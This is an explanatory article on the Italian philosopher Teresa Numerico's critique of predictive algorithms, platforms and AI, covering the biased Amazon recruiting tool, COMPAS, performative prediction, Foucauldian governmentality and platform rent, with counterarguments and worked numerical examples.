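# Teresa Numerico on the power of algorithms, platforms and AI

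## Who is Teresa Numerico, and which uses of AI does she criticise?

Teresa Numerico is an Italian philosopher of science and technology who teaches at Roma Tre University. She writes about computers, data and artificial intelligence, especially software that makes predictions about people, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, whether an applicant suits a job, or whether a borrower will repay. She argues that these predictions rest on weak reasoning, change the lives of the people they are about, and add to the power of the companies that own the data and the machines. She publishes mostly in Italian, and the English translations given here are unofficial.

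### From Turing to big data

Numerico came to the subject through the history of computing. Her *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists a first degree in philosophy at La Sapienza in Rome in 1993, with a dissertation on the birth of computability theory, the branch of logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. Her doctorate at the University of Bari, from 1995 to 1999, was on Alan Turing, the British mathematician who devised the theory's best-known abstract machine. She taught at Salerno, moved to Roma Tre in 2008 and became associate professor of philosophy of science there in November 2014. In July 2026 she signed *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull’atto del Governo n. 421* (2026) as associate professor of philosophy of technology. It is a brief to an Italian parliamentary committee on the national rules for applying the European AI Act.

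Her books follow roughly the same path. The first of them, *Alan Turing e l'intelligenza delle macchine*, appeared in 2005. *Web Dragons* (2007), with Ian Witten and Marco Gori, is about search engines, and Numerico wrote most of its chapter on who controls information. *L'umanista digitale* (2010) and *The Digital Humanist* (2015), the latter with Domenico Fiormonte and Francesca Tomasi, belong to the digital humanities, the use of computers to study texts and culture. Her main book on data is *Big data e algoritmi* (2021). But the phases overlap. In 2010 she published an article on Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and the origins of the internet, and in 2013 she gave a conference paper in Paris on cybernetics and big data. She also writes for the newspaper *il manifesto*.

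In *Dati, modelli e interpretazioni* (2018), Numerico examines distant reading, a method made famous by the literary scholar Franco Moretti. No critic can read more than a small fraction of all literature, so researchers use computers to look for patterns across whole collections. Numerico objects to the belief that the resulting figures come straight from the texts. She argues that data are as much a construction as theories are, since people choose the books in the collection and the labels for the words. Google's Ngram Viewer, which plots how often a term occurs in digitised books, also has gaps in its coverage of many languages and contains scanning errors.

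Three years later, in *Towards a Critique of Algorithmic Reason* (2021), Numerico extended several of the same arguments to data about people. "Algorithmic reason" is her name for replacing explanation and judgment with automated correlation. In both articles she draws on Evelyn Fox Keller, a philosopher of biology, for the point that once a discipline adopts a method, the method changes what the discipline studies. A bad method applied to novels results in a poor interpretation, but when applied to people it can lead to a lost job or a refused loan.

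### What she leaves out of her target

Numerico set out the limits of her criticism in a written round table in the journal *Rassegna Italiana di Sociologia*, which the sociologist Giovanni Semi introduced in *Presentazione* (2025). In her opening article, she writes that AI projects can be applied to many fields, even profitably, but she focuses on systems that predict people's characteristics, habits and preferences, or recognise them by their faces and other bodily measurements. She says she chose these systems because the most futuristic promises come from this area and because the sheer availability of personal data serves as a pretext for automating decisions about individuals.

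Two conditions separate the uses of AI she accepts from those she criticises, and the first is that past patterns continue. In her reply to the other participants in the round table that Semi edited, she says that relying on data is justified only in a "stable world", where this happens. She repeats the point in a newspaper piece, *Prove di memoria artificiale* (2024), where she writes that machine learning, which extracts patterns from examples, rests on the assumption that the past will repeat itself, and this is not guaranteed in social life.

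The other condition is a clear goal. In *Per una genealogia critica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), Numerico contrasts decisions about people with games such as chess and Go. In these games, a designer can state exactly what winning means, and anyone can check whether the program won. There is no equally exact definition of a good colleague or a deserving welfare applicant.

These conditions do not strictly separate things from people, since death rates in a large population may change slowly enough for an insurer to rely on them, while a physical process can change abruptly. Numerico objects to using statistics about a group to make a decision about one of its members, not to the statistics themselves. She does not condemn every tool that supports such decisions, and says the case would be different if the software worked beside human decision-makers and gave them the means to understand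 its inferences. In the same article, she also criticises systems that generate text and images, because they cannot guarantee that their output is true and tend to amplify stereotypes.

### The machinery, through a hiring system

Suppose a company receives thousands of job applications a year and wants software to choose whom to interview. It first converts each CV into a row of data, with columns for degree, years of experience, previous posts and gaps in employment. This is datafication, the turning of people's behaviour, traits and relations into digital records that machines can process. Numerico compares it with printing. The press brought books to many more readers, but people still had to interpret them, whereas a device that stores digital records can also sort them and act on them. The choice of columns matters because if a candidate spent two years caring for a parent, the record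 shows only a gap in employment unless somebody has added a column for the reason.

The company then needs training data, the past examples in which a machine learning system finds patterns. In Numerico's version of the example, it supplies the CVs of model employees. The program generalises from these cases instead of following written rules for what makes a good candidate. How it does so remains partly unknown even to its programmers, who can judge it only by its results. Specialists call this supervised learning because people provide examples with the right answers attached.

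What counts as a better or worse result depends on the objective function, the mathematical quantity that a system is built to maximise or minimise. A simple one for this case would work as follows. For each past employee *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the record, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if managers rated that person a success and 0 if they did not. The program computes a score *f*(*x*ᵢ) between 0 and 1. Its average error over *n* employees is

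*E* = (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))²

and training consists of adjusting *f* to make *E* as small as possible. A successful employee with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum; one with a score of 0.2 adds 0.64. The formula rewards agreement with old ratings. It has no term for fairness, and none for how the job will change next year.

Those ratings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants to know. It cannot measure in advance who will do the work well, so it uses its managers' past opinions instead. Numerico uses the word slightly differently. For her, the proxy is the ideal model that the system builds from the examples and that then replaces the goal. In hiring, both senses mean much the same thing, which is resemblance to the people the firm already valued. Her real-world example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it mostly selected men.

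A small *E* therefore shows only that the program reproduces the managers' ratings. If the managers were prejudiced, a program with no error would reproduce their prejudice. Numerico cites the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt on a related problem, which is that the features chosen to label the training data determine which patterns anyone can find in the data. Even without deliberate bias, a developer may leave out a feature that matters because they didn't think of it.

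### Licklider, Wiener and the origins of data science

Numerico looks to cybernetics to explain why anyone would expect such a procedure to understand people. Cybernetics is the study of communication and control in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched with a book in 1948. Its central idea was feedback, in which a living or mechanical agent adjusts its behaviour in response to messages from its surroundings. During the war, Wiener had worked on predicting the paths of enemy aircraft, a problem in which pilot and aeroplane behaved as a single system. In her 2024 history of AI, Numerico separates this tradition from the programme that took the name "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s. The AI researchers wanted to simulate the mind, while cybernetics led towards coupling people with machines. She judges that the cybernetic approach was more fruitful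 until at least the 2000s.

J. C. R. Licklider belongs to the second line. In October 1962 he took charge of the computing office of ARPA, the American defence research agency that later built Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), he started from the inconvenience that researchers had to take experimental results from the laboratory to the library and work out how they fitted with existing knowledge. Licklider proposed to put the whole "fund of knowledge" into a system in which its parts could interact directly. Numerico quotes his phrase that people would spend their time "controlling and monitoring the processing of information", while machines did the searching, the transforming and much of the testing for compatibility.

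Numerico finds two ideas in Licklider's approach that big data projects took up decades later. One is that processing everything is better than first selecting what is relevant. The other is that the human being moves from interpreter to supervisor. Together, these ideas lead towards the 2008 argument by Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, that correlation could replace theory if there were enough data. For this reason, she calls Licklider's approach the "missing link" between cybernetics and data-driven science.

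Numerico sometimes reads a lot into Licklider's text. He wrote that people would still read and think and, "hopefully, have insights and make discoveries". She takes "hopefully" as a sign that he doubted whether human ingenuity would still matter, but it can just as well express an ordinary hope about what researchers might do with the time they saved. His book was also about recorded knowledge, which is very different from the data traces that shoppers and job applicants leave behind.

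A later text, written by Licklider and his colleague Robert Taylor in 1968, comes closer. It describes OLIVER, an imagined digital assistant that would note what its user did, read and bought, and would know the user's friends and values. Numerico regards OLIVER as a forerunner of both big data research on society and today's digital assistants. Commercial platforms now collect similar data, but they keep it for their own purposes, whereas OLIVER was to take notes, or stop taking them, at the user's command. Numerico does not address this large difference in her comparison.

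The first half of this genealogy is documented. Licklider attended one of the Macy conferences, the American meetings at which cybernetics took shape, and went to the dinners that Wiener organised at the end of the 1940s. His place in the prehistory of the internet, which later made mass data collection possible, is also well established. Numerico relies mainly on resemblance to link his library to big data. She writes of a "profound influence", but her grounds are that his conclusions "seemed very similar" to the aims of the later projects, and she cites no data scientist who worked from his book. Her evidence supports the view that Licklider stated the idea early and clearly, but does not establish that he was its source.

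The other half of her history concerns Wiener, who doubted that his own mathematics would suit society. Good social statistics, he wrote, need "long runs under essentially constant conditions". In the hiring example, a company needs many cases from the same kind of post to estimate how often people with a certain background succeed in it. If the work, the managers and the labour market change every few years, the older cases describe a job that no longer exists. Wiener concluded that the human sciences were a poor place to test a new mathematical technique, but Numerico points out that data science has still made human behaviour its main interest.

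More data answers only part of Wiener's worry, even if he had no idea how much would one day be available. Records of ten million people from a single year can reveal finer differences between groups than a smaller sample could, but they still cover only a short run of time, so they contain little information about what will happen when conditions change.

### Knowledge and power

For Numerico, this history is also about who gets to interpret the world. In her 2024 newspaper article, she follows the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who argued that people have always stored memory outside themselves, in drawings, writing and print. Galileo's readers still had to understand his books for themselves, but with machine learning people hand over part of the understanding as well. The more functions they automate in this way, the more they depend on whoever controls the devices. She writes that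 automatic interpretation changes the relations of "power/knowledge", a term from Michel Foucault.

Numerico raises the same concern in *Big data e algoritmi*. Antonelli's review, *Una radicale società della digitalizzazione* (2021), stresses her point that programmers and platform owners make choices and reproduce prejudices through machines that appear neutral. The publisher's description of *Big data e algoritmi prospettive critiche* (2021) adds that where goals are uncertain, those who set the criteria can hide behind an opaque device and avoid responsibility for unjust outcomes.

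In the hiring system, the company chooses the examples, decides what success means and keeps the program closed to inspection. A rejected applicant who wants to contest the decision faces a question about knowledge, whether the score is good evidence, and a question about power, whether anyone has to answer the challenge. In her reply in the round table that Semi edited, Numerico calls the link between knowledge and power structural and very close. It is central to her reasoning that passing off a system as objective in itself serves the interests of those who built it. She adds that this outcome was not inevitable, and attributes it to the historical and geopolitical conditions in which the present systems arose.

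## Why does she distrust predictions about individual people?

Numerico makes her fullest case against predictions about individuals in the opening article of the 2025 round table that Semi edited. She objects to every stage of the process, from the choice of categories to the decision about one person.

### Categories and counts

Before a computer can look for patterns, somebody has to decide which things count as the same. Numerico takes this point from *Sorting Things Out*, a 1999 book by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who wrote that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They thought this was unavoidable and not always bad, but they saw an ethical choice in it. Numerico concludes that those who make the categories should state their criteria and be ready to revise them. Doing so is harder when an algorithm forms the groups from more data than anyone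 can read.

Counting raises the same problem. Numerico cites Deborah Stone's *Counting* (2020). Stone's starkest example is the early American census, which counted a slave as three-fifths of a person to settle a dispute between North and South. Even if the arithmetic was correct, the total reflected a political bargain. A lender also has to decide whether a payment thirty days late is a default before it can count defaults. Stone argues that if numbers are used to decide people's fates, the people who count should justify their judgments as judges do, and somebody should have the authority to make exceptions.

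All this is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the predictions are bad. Thermometers work even though temperature scales also began with a choice. Numerico also needs the claim that the machine's training examples reflect past inequality.

### Amazon's hiring system

Her main example is the recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described its design for Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models, each for a specific type of job and location. Each model recognised some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs, and the tool gave applicants one to five stars. Amazon had received the CVs over ten years, mostly from men.

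By 2015 Amazon knew that its ratings of candidates for technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon made the models treat these terms neutrally but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways, and it had disbanded the team by early 2017.

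Numerico writes that the system learned from the CVs of people Amazon had already hired, but Dastin reported that it learned from CVs submitted to the company. Men dominated both groups, so her point about bias still holds. She doesn't mention that the tool also often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random. It is unclear how much harm the tool did. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, though the company did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

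Numerico calls the general problem naturalisation. Once old records serve as the model of a good employee or a safe borrower, the effects of past discrimination look like qualities of the people themselves.

Paola Rudan of the University of Bologna, who took part in the same round table, thinks Numerico still makes categories sound too much like a programmer's choices from a list of options, some fairer than others. Numerico calls categories arbitrary and discusses ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures that led to offensive categories for people on the margins of society. Rudan thinks categories express historical relations of domination, which have shaped how people perceive one another. She points to online platforms for domestic work, which profit from presenting women as naturally suited to care, while profiles and ratings devalue the work of Black and migrant women. She accepts that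 better programming can correct some discriminatory results, but sees no purely technical answer.

Amazon's experience fits Rudan's account well. The whole vocabulary of the CVs reflected the difference between men's and women's careers, so an engineer could not remove the bias by deleting one badly chosen term.

In her reply, Numerico calls Rudan's perspective extremely fruitful and disputes none of it. She says she had concentrated on representation, perhaps for lack of space, and had left the politics in the background. She adds that objective functions can segregate people as well as training data can, especially when nobody states them openly, and she takes up Rudan's call for collective action against the "social grids" of classification. She does not say whether she still considers the categories arbitrary. Their positions were already close, since Numerico's opening article had traced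 the bias in the data to a history of inequality. But the difference matters for remedies, because changing a social order takes more than a careful designer making better choices.

### From the group to the person

Even if the categories were sensible and the data fair, Numerico would still object to treating a frequency in a group as a verdict on one member.

Numerico (2021), in *Tecnologia digitale, dati e algoritmi per riorganizzare gli schemi dell'esperienza cognitiva*, identifies two assumptions behind such predictions. The familiar one is that the past will repeat itself. The second, similarity, is that people who share some recorded traits will also behave alike, whatever else separates them. She takes an example from the media theorist Wendy Chun. The Chicago police drew up a "hot list" of people likely to kill or be killed, and their algorithm did not need racial categories to discriminate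 by race, because data on neighbourhoods were enough.

Predicting what one person will do is difficult even without prejudice. In an invented case, a 22-year-old man with no convictions belongs both to young men, 40% of whom are arrested again, and to first offenders, 15% of whom are. Both figures are correct, but neither is his individual risk. An analyst can look only at young male first offenders, then add employment, address and schooling, but each added trait leaves fewer past cases to count, so somebody has to decide where to stop. Even so, a group frequency may be the best evidence available about a stranger, which Numerico doesn't address when she says flatly that we cannot use statistics to judge single cases.

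Her example from criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. It uses up to 137 pieces of information about a defendant to produce a score from 1 to 10. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23.5% of white defendants. COMPAS's maker replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both findings can be true because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among black defendants overall. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and that a formula using only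 age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate.

Numerico classes such tools under abduction, which is reasoning back from signs to a hypothesis that would explain them. A detective can test a suspicion by looking for fingerprints, but a court that infers from a score that someone is dangerous has no crime to investigate yet, and often acts on the hypothesis without testing it. The term "abduction" fits the court's inference about a person's hidden disposition better than it fits the calculation of the score, which is ordinary statistics.

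She goes further and says that nobody can assess how reliable these tools are, because everything depends on how people entered the training data, what they counted as a correlation and how they projected it forward. This is too strong, since ProPublica, Dressel and Farid all tested COMPAS without seeing inside it, by comparing its scores with what happened afterwards. Her complaint applies better to institutions that never make this comparison. In the *Book of Abstracts* (2026) for a conference of SIpEIA, the Italian society for AI ethics, she argues more broadly that knowledge creation is moving from a public, collective activity to a private, profit-driven one, and that shared ways of checking beliefs may erode as a result.

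### Husserl's warning and Arendt's telescope

Numerico uses two philosophers to explain what is lost when nobody checks. The first is Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who worried in the 1930s that science was turning into technique. In *The Crisis of European Sciences* he called the conversion of mathematics into formal logic "perfectly legitimate, indeed necessary", provided that its practitioners kept in mind what had made it knowledge about the world. He feared that people would handle the symbols correctly but forget what they stood for.

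In *Towards a Critique of Algorithmic Reason*, Numerico applies Husserl's argument to data about people. In the hiring system, someone who remembers how the column for employment gaps was created can notice that it groups carers with people who could not find work, which someone who sees only that gaps correlate with low ratings cannot do. Husserl was writing about mathematics and natural science, but Numerico thinks his argument applies more strongly to society, where the objects are less certain. A careful data scientist could meet Husserl's condition, so the argument counts against careless use of scores but not against careful use.

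Numerico takes the example of Galileo's telescope from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). The telescope extended the senses, which had proved unreliable, but people still used their reason to judge what the images meant. She argues that algorithms take over the judging too. They perform the abstraction, determining which features matter and which cases belong together, and she fears that this leaves no room for doubt or for detecting errors.

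The contrast is slightly overstated. People still choose the data and the goal, and Numerico grants that they interpret the output. Galileo's contemporaries also lacked a full theory of how his lenses worked, but they could test the telescope on distant buildings whose details they already knew. Comparing a score with what people later do can likewise give grounds for trusting it.

### Can a probability be false?

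In the same article, Numerico seems to rule this out. She writes that the probabilistic results of algorithmic reason "can never be false". If a system gives a high probability that somebody is unsuitable for a job, it still leaves some chance that the person is suitable, so neither outcome contradicts the prediction.

Take an invented example. A bank's system gives each of 100 loan applicants an 80% risk of default, and the bank lends to all of them. One applicant repays. This refutes nothing, because the score implied that about 20 of the 100 would. But suppose that 50 repay. If the applicants' fortunes are independent of one another, the number who repay should vary around 20 with a standard deviation of

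√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4

so 50 lies seven and a half standard deviations above the expected figure. The chance of at least 50 repayments, if the score were right, is far below one in a billion. The score is wrong, and the bank knows it.

Numerico is therefore right about a single prediction but wrong about the system that makes it. Her claim is close to true, however, in a case she does not work through. If the bank refuses everyone with a risk above 50%, it turns away all 100 applicants and never learns that half of them would have repaid, which could have shown the score to be false. These people will also be missing from the data if the bank later retrains the system on its own loans.

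Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from internet searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Its engineers tested 50 million search terms to find the best matches for only 1,152 data points, so some were likely to match by chance. David Lazer and colleagues, whom Numerico cites, found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they reached more than double the official figure. These errors came to light because the estimates could be checked against official counts of visits to doctors, published every week. Numerico concludes that no correlation means much without further analysis. The case supports her on this, but it concerns a whole population, so it has no bearing on her objection to judging individuals.

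### Judges and scores

Anyone who rejects a score has to say what should replace it. A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial also uses past cases to predict what one person will do, but does not write down how. If the score makes fewer mistakes than the judge, refusing to use it means that more people sit in jail needlessly or more fail to return to court.

The best-known evidence comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a program to predict who would fail to appear in court, which was the risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. They faced the same problem as the bank, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back. To get around it, they relied on the fact that some judges are stricter than others, though they see similar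 defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, used the program to choose which of them to jail until it matched the strict judges' rate, and compared the results. In their simulation, the program could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear.

This result is a serious difficulty for Numerico. It came from a simulation, and judges may properly care about things the program ignored. But the comparison used observed outcomes, and it suggests that a group frequency can lead to better decisions overall than a trained person's impression of the individual. She can still reply that a defendant can ask a judge for reasons, and that being right more often on average does not make the decision about any one defendant right.

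### How predictable are lives?

Bail is a narrow question about the near future. For broader ones, the evidence favours Numerico. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families from data gathered since birth. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the results for the 160 models submitted. The measure was

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of guessing the average)

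so that 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on giving everybody the same average value. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent lost a job. Since these are squared errors, the typical error is the square root of what remains. For hardship that is √0.77, or about 0.88, which means that the best model's typical error was only 12% smaller than that of someone who knew nothing about the family.

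Because the six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same survey, from household income to whether the child ate breakfast on school days. They prepared over 15,000 features from the years up to age nine and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were still not very predictable, and even for those that were, this elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one.

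These studies have their own limits. Cantrell and colleagues used about 2,100 families, looked six years ahead and kept to standard methods available when they began. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used a newer method, writing out the lives of about 65,000 people in a German household survey as sequences of events and using them to train a language model that had already learned from general text. The model correctly predicted the next event in a person's life 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best older method. The gain was larger when it also had to predict the person's age at the event, with 35.3% correct against 15.0%, but it still got the event or the age wrong in almost two cases out of three.

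The life histories that the model generated also reproduced the gender wage gap and the income that women lose after having children, though nobody had programmed it to find either. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has captured real social patterns. Numerico and Rudan fear this, because if a bank or a personnel office used the same model, its forecasts for particular women would reflect those patterns.

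A score with a low *R*² can still be useful. If half of a bank's customers had a 5% risk of default and the other half 15%, and the bank could tell them apart perfectly, its *R*² would be about 0.03, as low as the figure for job loss in the Challenge. Yet one group would default three times as often as the other, and a bank that ignored this would lose money. But 85% of the riskier group would repay, so most of the people the bank turned away would have good reason to resent the score. Evidence that scores improve decisions overall therefore does not answer her complaint.

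### Forecasts of world events

Machines have meanwhile become very good at another kind of prediction, forecasting public events. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) had thought a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he had changed his mind by August 2026. AI systems then held five of the top ten places, including first, in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems. In a separate comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 a year before.

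This does weaken one part of Numerico's argument. She often writes as if the contingency of social life were enough to defeat prediction by machine, and elections and wars are as contingent as anything. It doesn't follow that a machine can foresee whether a particular borrower will repay. A forecaster of world events can read thousands of reports about one conflict and revise the estimate as news arrives, while a lender may have a few dozen entries about an applicant and decides once. The contests also score accuracy over many questions, so a system can win and still be badly wrong about some of them, but a loan applicant depends on the answer to just one. A forecast in a contest also doesn't stop the event from taking place. Everyone can check an election forecast against the result, whereas an applicant who is refused a loan gets no chance to show that they would have repaid it.

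## How do prediction and platforms create power, and what does she take from Foucault?

In the round table that Semi edited, Numerico argues that predicting is also, to some extent, prescribing when whoever predicts holds power. A bank that wrongly expects a woman to default can refuse her a loan, whereas a neighbour who expects the same has no say in the decision.

In her 2021 critique of algorithmic reason, Numerico wrote that predictions about society introduce "a level of normativity", because they influence the behaviour they were only supposed to anticipate. This effect connects her doubts about knowledge with her account of power.

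### A loan refusal and what follows

Suppose a bank refuses a courier a loan for a van because its system puts her risk of default at 30%. She can borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate, or do without the van and earn less. Either way, she is more likely to miss a payment on a loan or her rent. If she does, the missed payment goes into her credit file, the next lender's system gives her a worse score, and the first bank can point to the file as proof that it was right.

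Laura Sartori, a sociologist at the University of Bologna who also took part in the round table, points to redlining as a historical precedent. From the 1930s to the 1960s, American mortgage lenders treated whole districts as bad risks. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (2021), the economists Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared streets on either side of the lines on official risk maps. They found that home ownership and house values suffered on the lower-graded side over the following decades. They also looked at similar pairs of streets with no line between them, to separate the effect of the maps from differences that already existed.

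Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea, which is not Numerico's. Juan Perdomo and colleagues set it out in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model somebody uses. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use, the expected error is

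PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

where ℓ measures the error on one case *z*. The settings θ appear twice, since they determine both the forecast and the data that will test it. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

In an invented example, a bank predicts a default risk *s* for a group of borrowers and charges them more interest the higher *s* is, which makes their actual default rate 0.1 + 0.5*s*. If the bank first predicts 30%, then 25% default. It retrains the model, predicts 25%, and 22.5% default. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 20%, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The forecast is now exactly right, so an auditor who compared scores with outcomes would approve it. But if the bank had charged these people as if they carried no risk,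 only 10% would have defaulted, so half of the defaults result from the interest rate the bank set using its forecast.

This supports Numerico's case better than her claim that probabilities can never be false. Checking scores against later events can show that a system is badly calibrated, but not how far the system caused those events.

Forecasts can also help prevent what they predict. One of Numerico's examples is software that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. If a school gives those pupils extra teaching and they stay, the forecast turns out wrong but has helped them. She tends to describe the normative effect as a vicious circle, but the institution still has the power to decide what to do with the score, and whether the effect harms people depends on that decision.

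### Foucault at second hand

Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, developed the idea of governmentality in lectures of 1977–78 to describe ways of steering a population's conduct that do not rely mainly on commands. He contrasted responses to plague and smallpox. During plague outbreaks, the authorities confined people to their houses and inspected them street by street. Eighteenth-century officials dealing with smallpox needed statistics more than obedience from each person. They counted deaths by age and place, with and without inoculation, and tried to bring down the highest death rates.

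Foucault was also interested in subjectivation, the process by which people come to see themselves as a certain kind of person and behave as one. Someone who checks her credit score every month and keeps an old card open to protect it has learned to see herself as a credit risk and act accordingly.

Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns adapted governmentality to big data in a 2013 article in French. In what they call "algorithmic governmentality", companies and states collect vast amounts of data, search it for correlations with software, and use the resulting profiles to anticipate what people may do and act on it beforehand. Numerico quotes their definition, which includes the aim to "affect in advance possible behaviours". Rouvroy and Berns argue that the process largely bypasses the person, because it works with fragments of her data and with profiles that cover many people, and nobody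 has to ask what she intends. They call its rationality "(a)normative" because nobody announces a norm that she could dispute, even though her conduct may change.

Numerico relies more on intermediaries such as Rouvroy, Berns and Bernard Stiegler than on Foucault himself. She uses Foucault's vocabulary but cites none of his works in her two contributions to the round table or her 2021 critique. She cites Rouvroy and Berns when she says that prediction becomes prescription, and Stiegler when she discusses the governmentality of technologies that store memory outside the body. She also takes from Stiegler the claim that automatic government no longer needs "disparation", individuals or meaning. Disparation, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, refers to the slight difference between the images the two eyes receive, which lets people see depth. Stiegler feared that automatic systems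 would remove similar differences between people's points of view, from which new ideas arise.

This indirect route leaves a problem that Numerico does not resolve. Rouvroy and Berns describe a form of power that can operate without subjects, but in her reply to the round table Numerico says that resistance needs subjectivation, and that digital technologies are already deeply involved in it. The two claims can fit different moments in the courier's case. The bank calculates the courier's score without consulting her, but once she learns of the refusal, she may start to arrange her life around the next decision.

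The other influence is Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher of the Frankfurt School. *I tycoon sono allergici alle regole* (Numerico, 2025), an essay on Silicon Valley's turn to Donald Trump, says that the political battle takes place within the use of technology. In a note to that statement, Numerico credits Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) with showing that technology is ideological and not neutral. But Marcuse thought domination was already part of how techniques were conceived and built, before anyone used them. Numerico's own argument about objective functions is closer to his position than that statement is, because a company that trains a hiring program to reproduce its managers' ratings has made a political choice before anyone uses the program.

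### Owning the connection

A company that scores people gains power over them. Platforms, the digital intermediaries that connect users, workers or firms, have another source of power, which Numerico describes mainly in her round-table reply. Booking sites and delivery apps own the connection between supply and demand, but not the hotel rooms or restaurants. They take what she calls a sort of rent from every transaction.

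Numerico says that platforms push business risk onto workers and other firms. A hypothetical hotel lets 20 rooms a night at €100 each through a booking site that charges 15% commission, so the site earns €300. If half the rooms stay empty, the site loses €150, while the hotel loses €850 and still has to heat the building and pay its staff. The hotel could leave the site, but people who book there would no longer find it in their searches. Numerico calls this threat the "blackmail of exclusion".

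Numerico thinks platforms are better placed than industrial firms to plan a monopoly. Economists usually explain this by the network effect, in which more hotels on a site attract more travellers, who attract more hotels. A company that owns the connection may be able to charge rent, but competition can prevent this, since hotels can list their rooms on several sites and couriers can work for several apps. Uber connected passengers and drivers on a huge scale, yet did not report its first annual operating profit until 2023.

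Numerico also cites the investor Peter Thiel for the view that competition is for losers. She gives his 2007 essay *The Straussian Moment* as the source, but the phrase is the title of an article he published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2014. She argues that Thiel openly wants markets in which one company owns the space and sets the rules, while others pursue the same goal quietly.

Numerico considers those private rules as important as the rent. In her essay on the tycoons, she compares platforms to fiefs and their owners to rulers above the law. An owner can change a fee, a ranking or the conditions for working without negotiating with anybody. But the people who follow these rules are also subject to national law, and a court has confirmed that a rider in Italy remains under Italian labour law.

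### Attention, data and hidden work

Platforms that earn money from advertising need people to keep looking. Numerico writes that they built recommendation systems to keep engagement high, even when this promoted false but sensational material, and sold data about people's preferences and weaknesses to others who wanted to influence them. She traces the methods partly to B. J. Fogg's work on habits and to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's "nudge", which steers people by changing how choices appear, without forbidding anything. She grants that both began with good intentions but objects that they treat human beings as machines to be reprogrammed.

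She may overestimate how well this works. Maximilian Maier and colleagues re-examined a large collection of nudge experiments in 2022 and, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, found an average effect close to zero. Their finding counts against the idea that anyone with the right technique can steer people at will, though it does not cover recommendation systems, which can run thousands of trials on the same person. A media sociologist writing in the Italian magazine Doppiozero calls the power to manipulate individual minds very doubtful and hard to prove, and would rather investigate the companies' economic and political power. Even if this criticism is right, Numerico's account of rent holds, because a hotel pays its commission whether or not its guests were manipulated.

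Numerico draws on Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that companies now appropriate social life through data as colonial powers once appropriated land. They call this data colonialism. Numerico adds that a digital record puts a new layer over the things it describes, and that whoever stores the record controls this layer entirely.

The comparison with colonisation has an obvious weakness. A farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, but a shopper still has her purchases after they are recorded in a database. The shopper loses control over what others infer from the data and how they use those inferences. Numerico acknowledges the dispute and refers readers to critics of the term. She also distinguishes between the two forms of colonisation when she says that peoples who suffered the territorial and openly violent form have the most fertile proposals for undoing the digital one.

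Ciccarelli (2022) raises a different difficulty with theories of extraction. He argues that if human nature and data production are the same thing, we have to imagine a subject who is always at work producing data. It then becomes hard to distinguish chatting with friends from doing a job.

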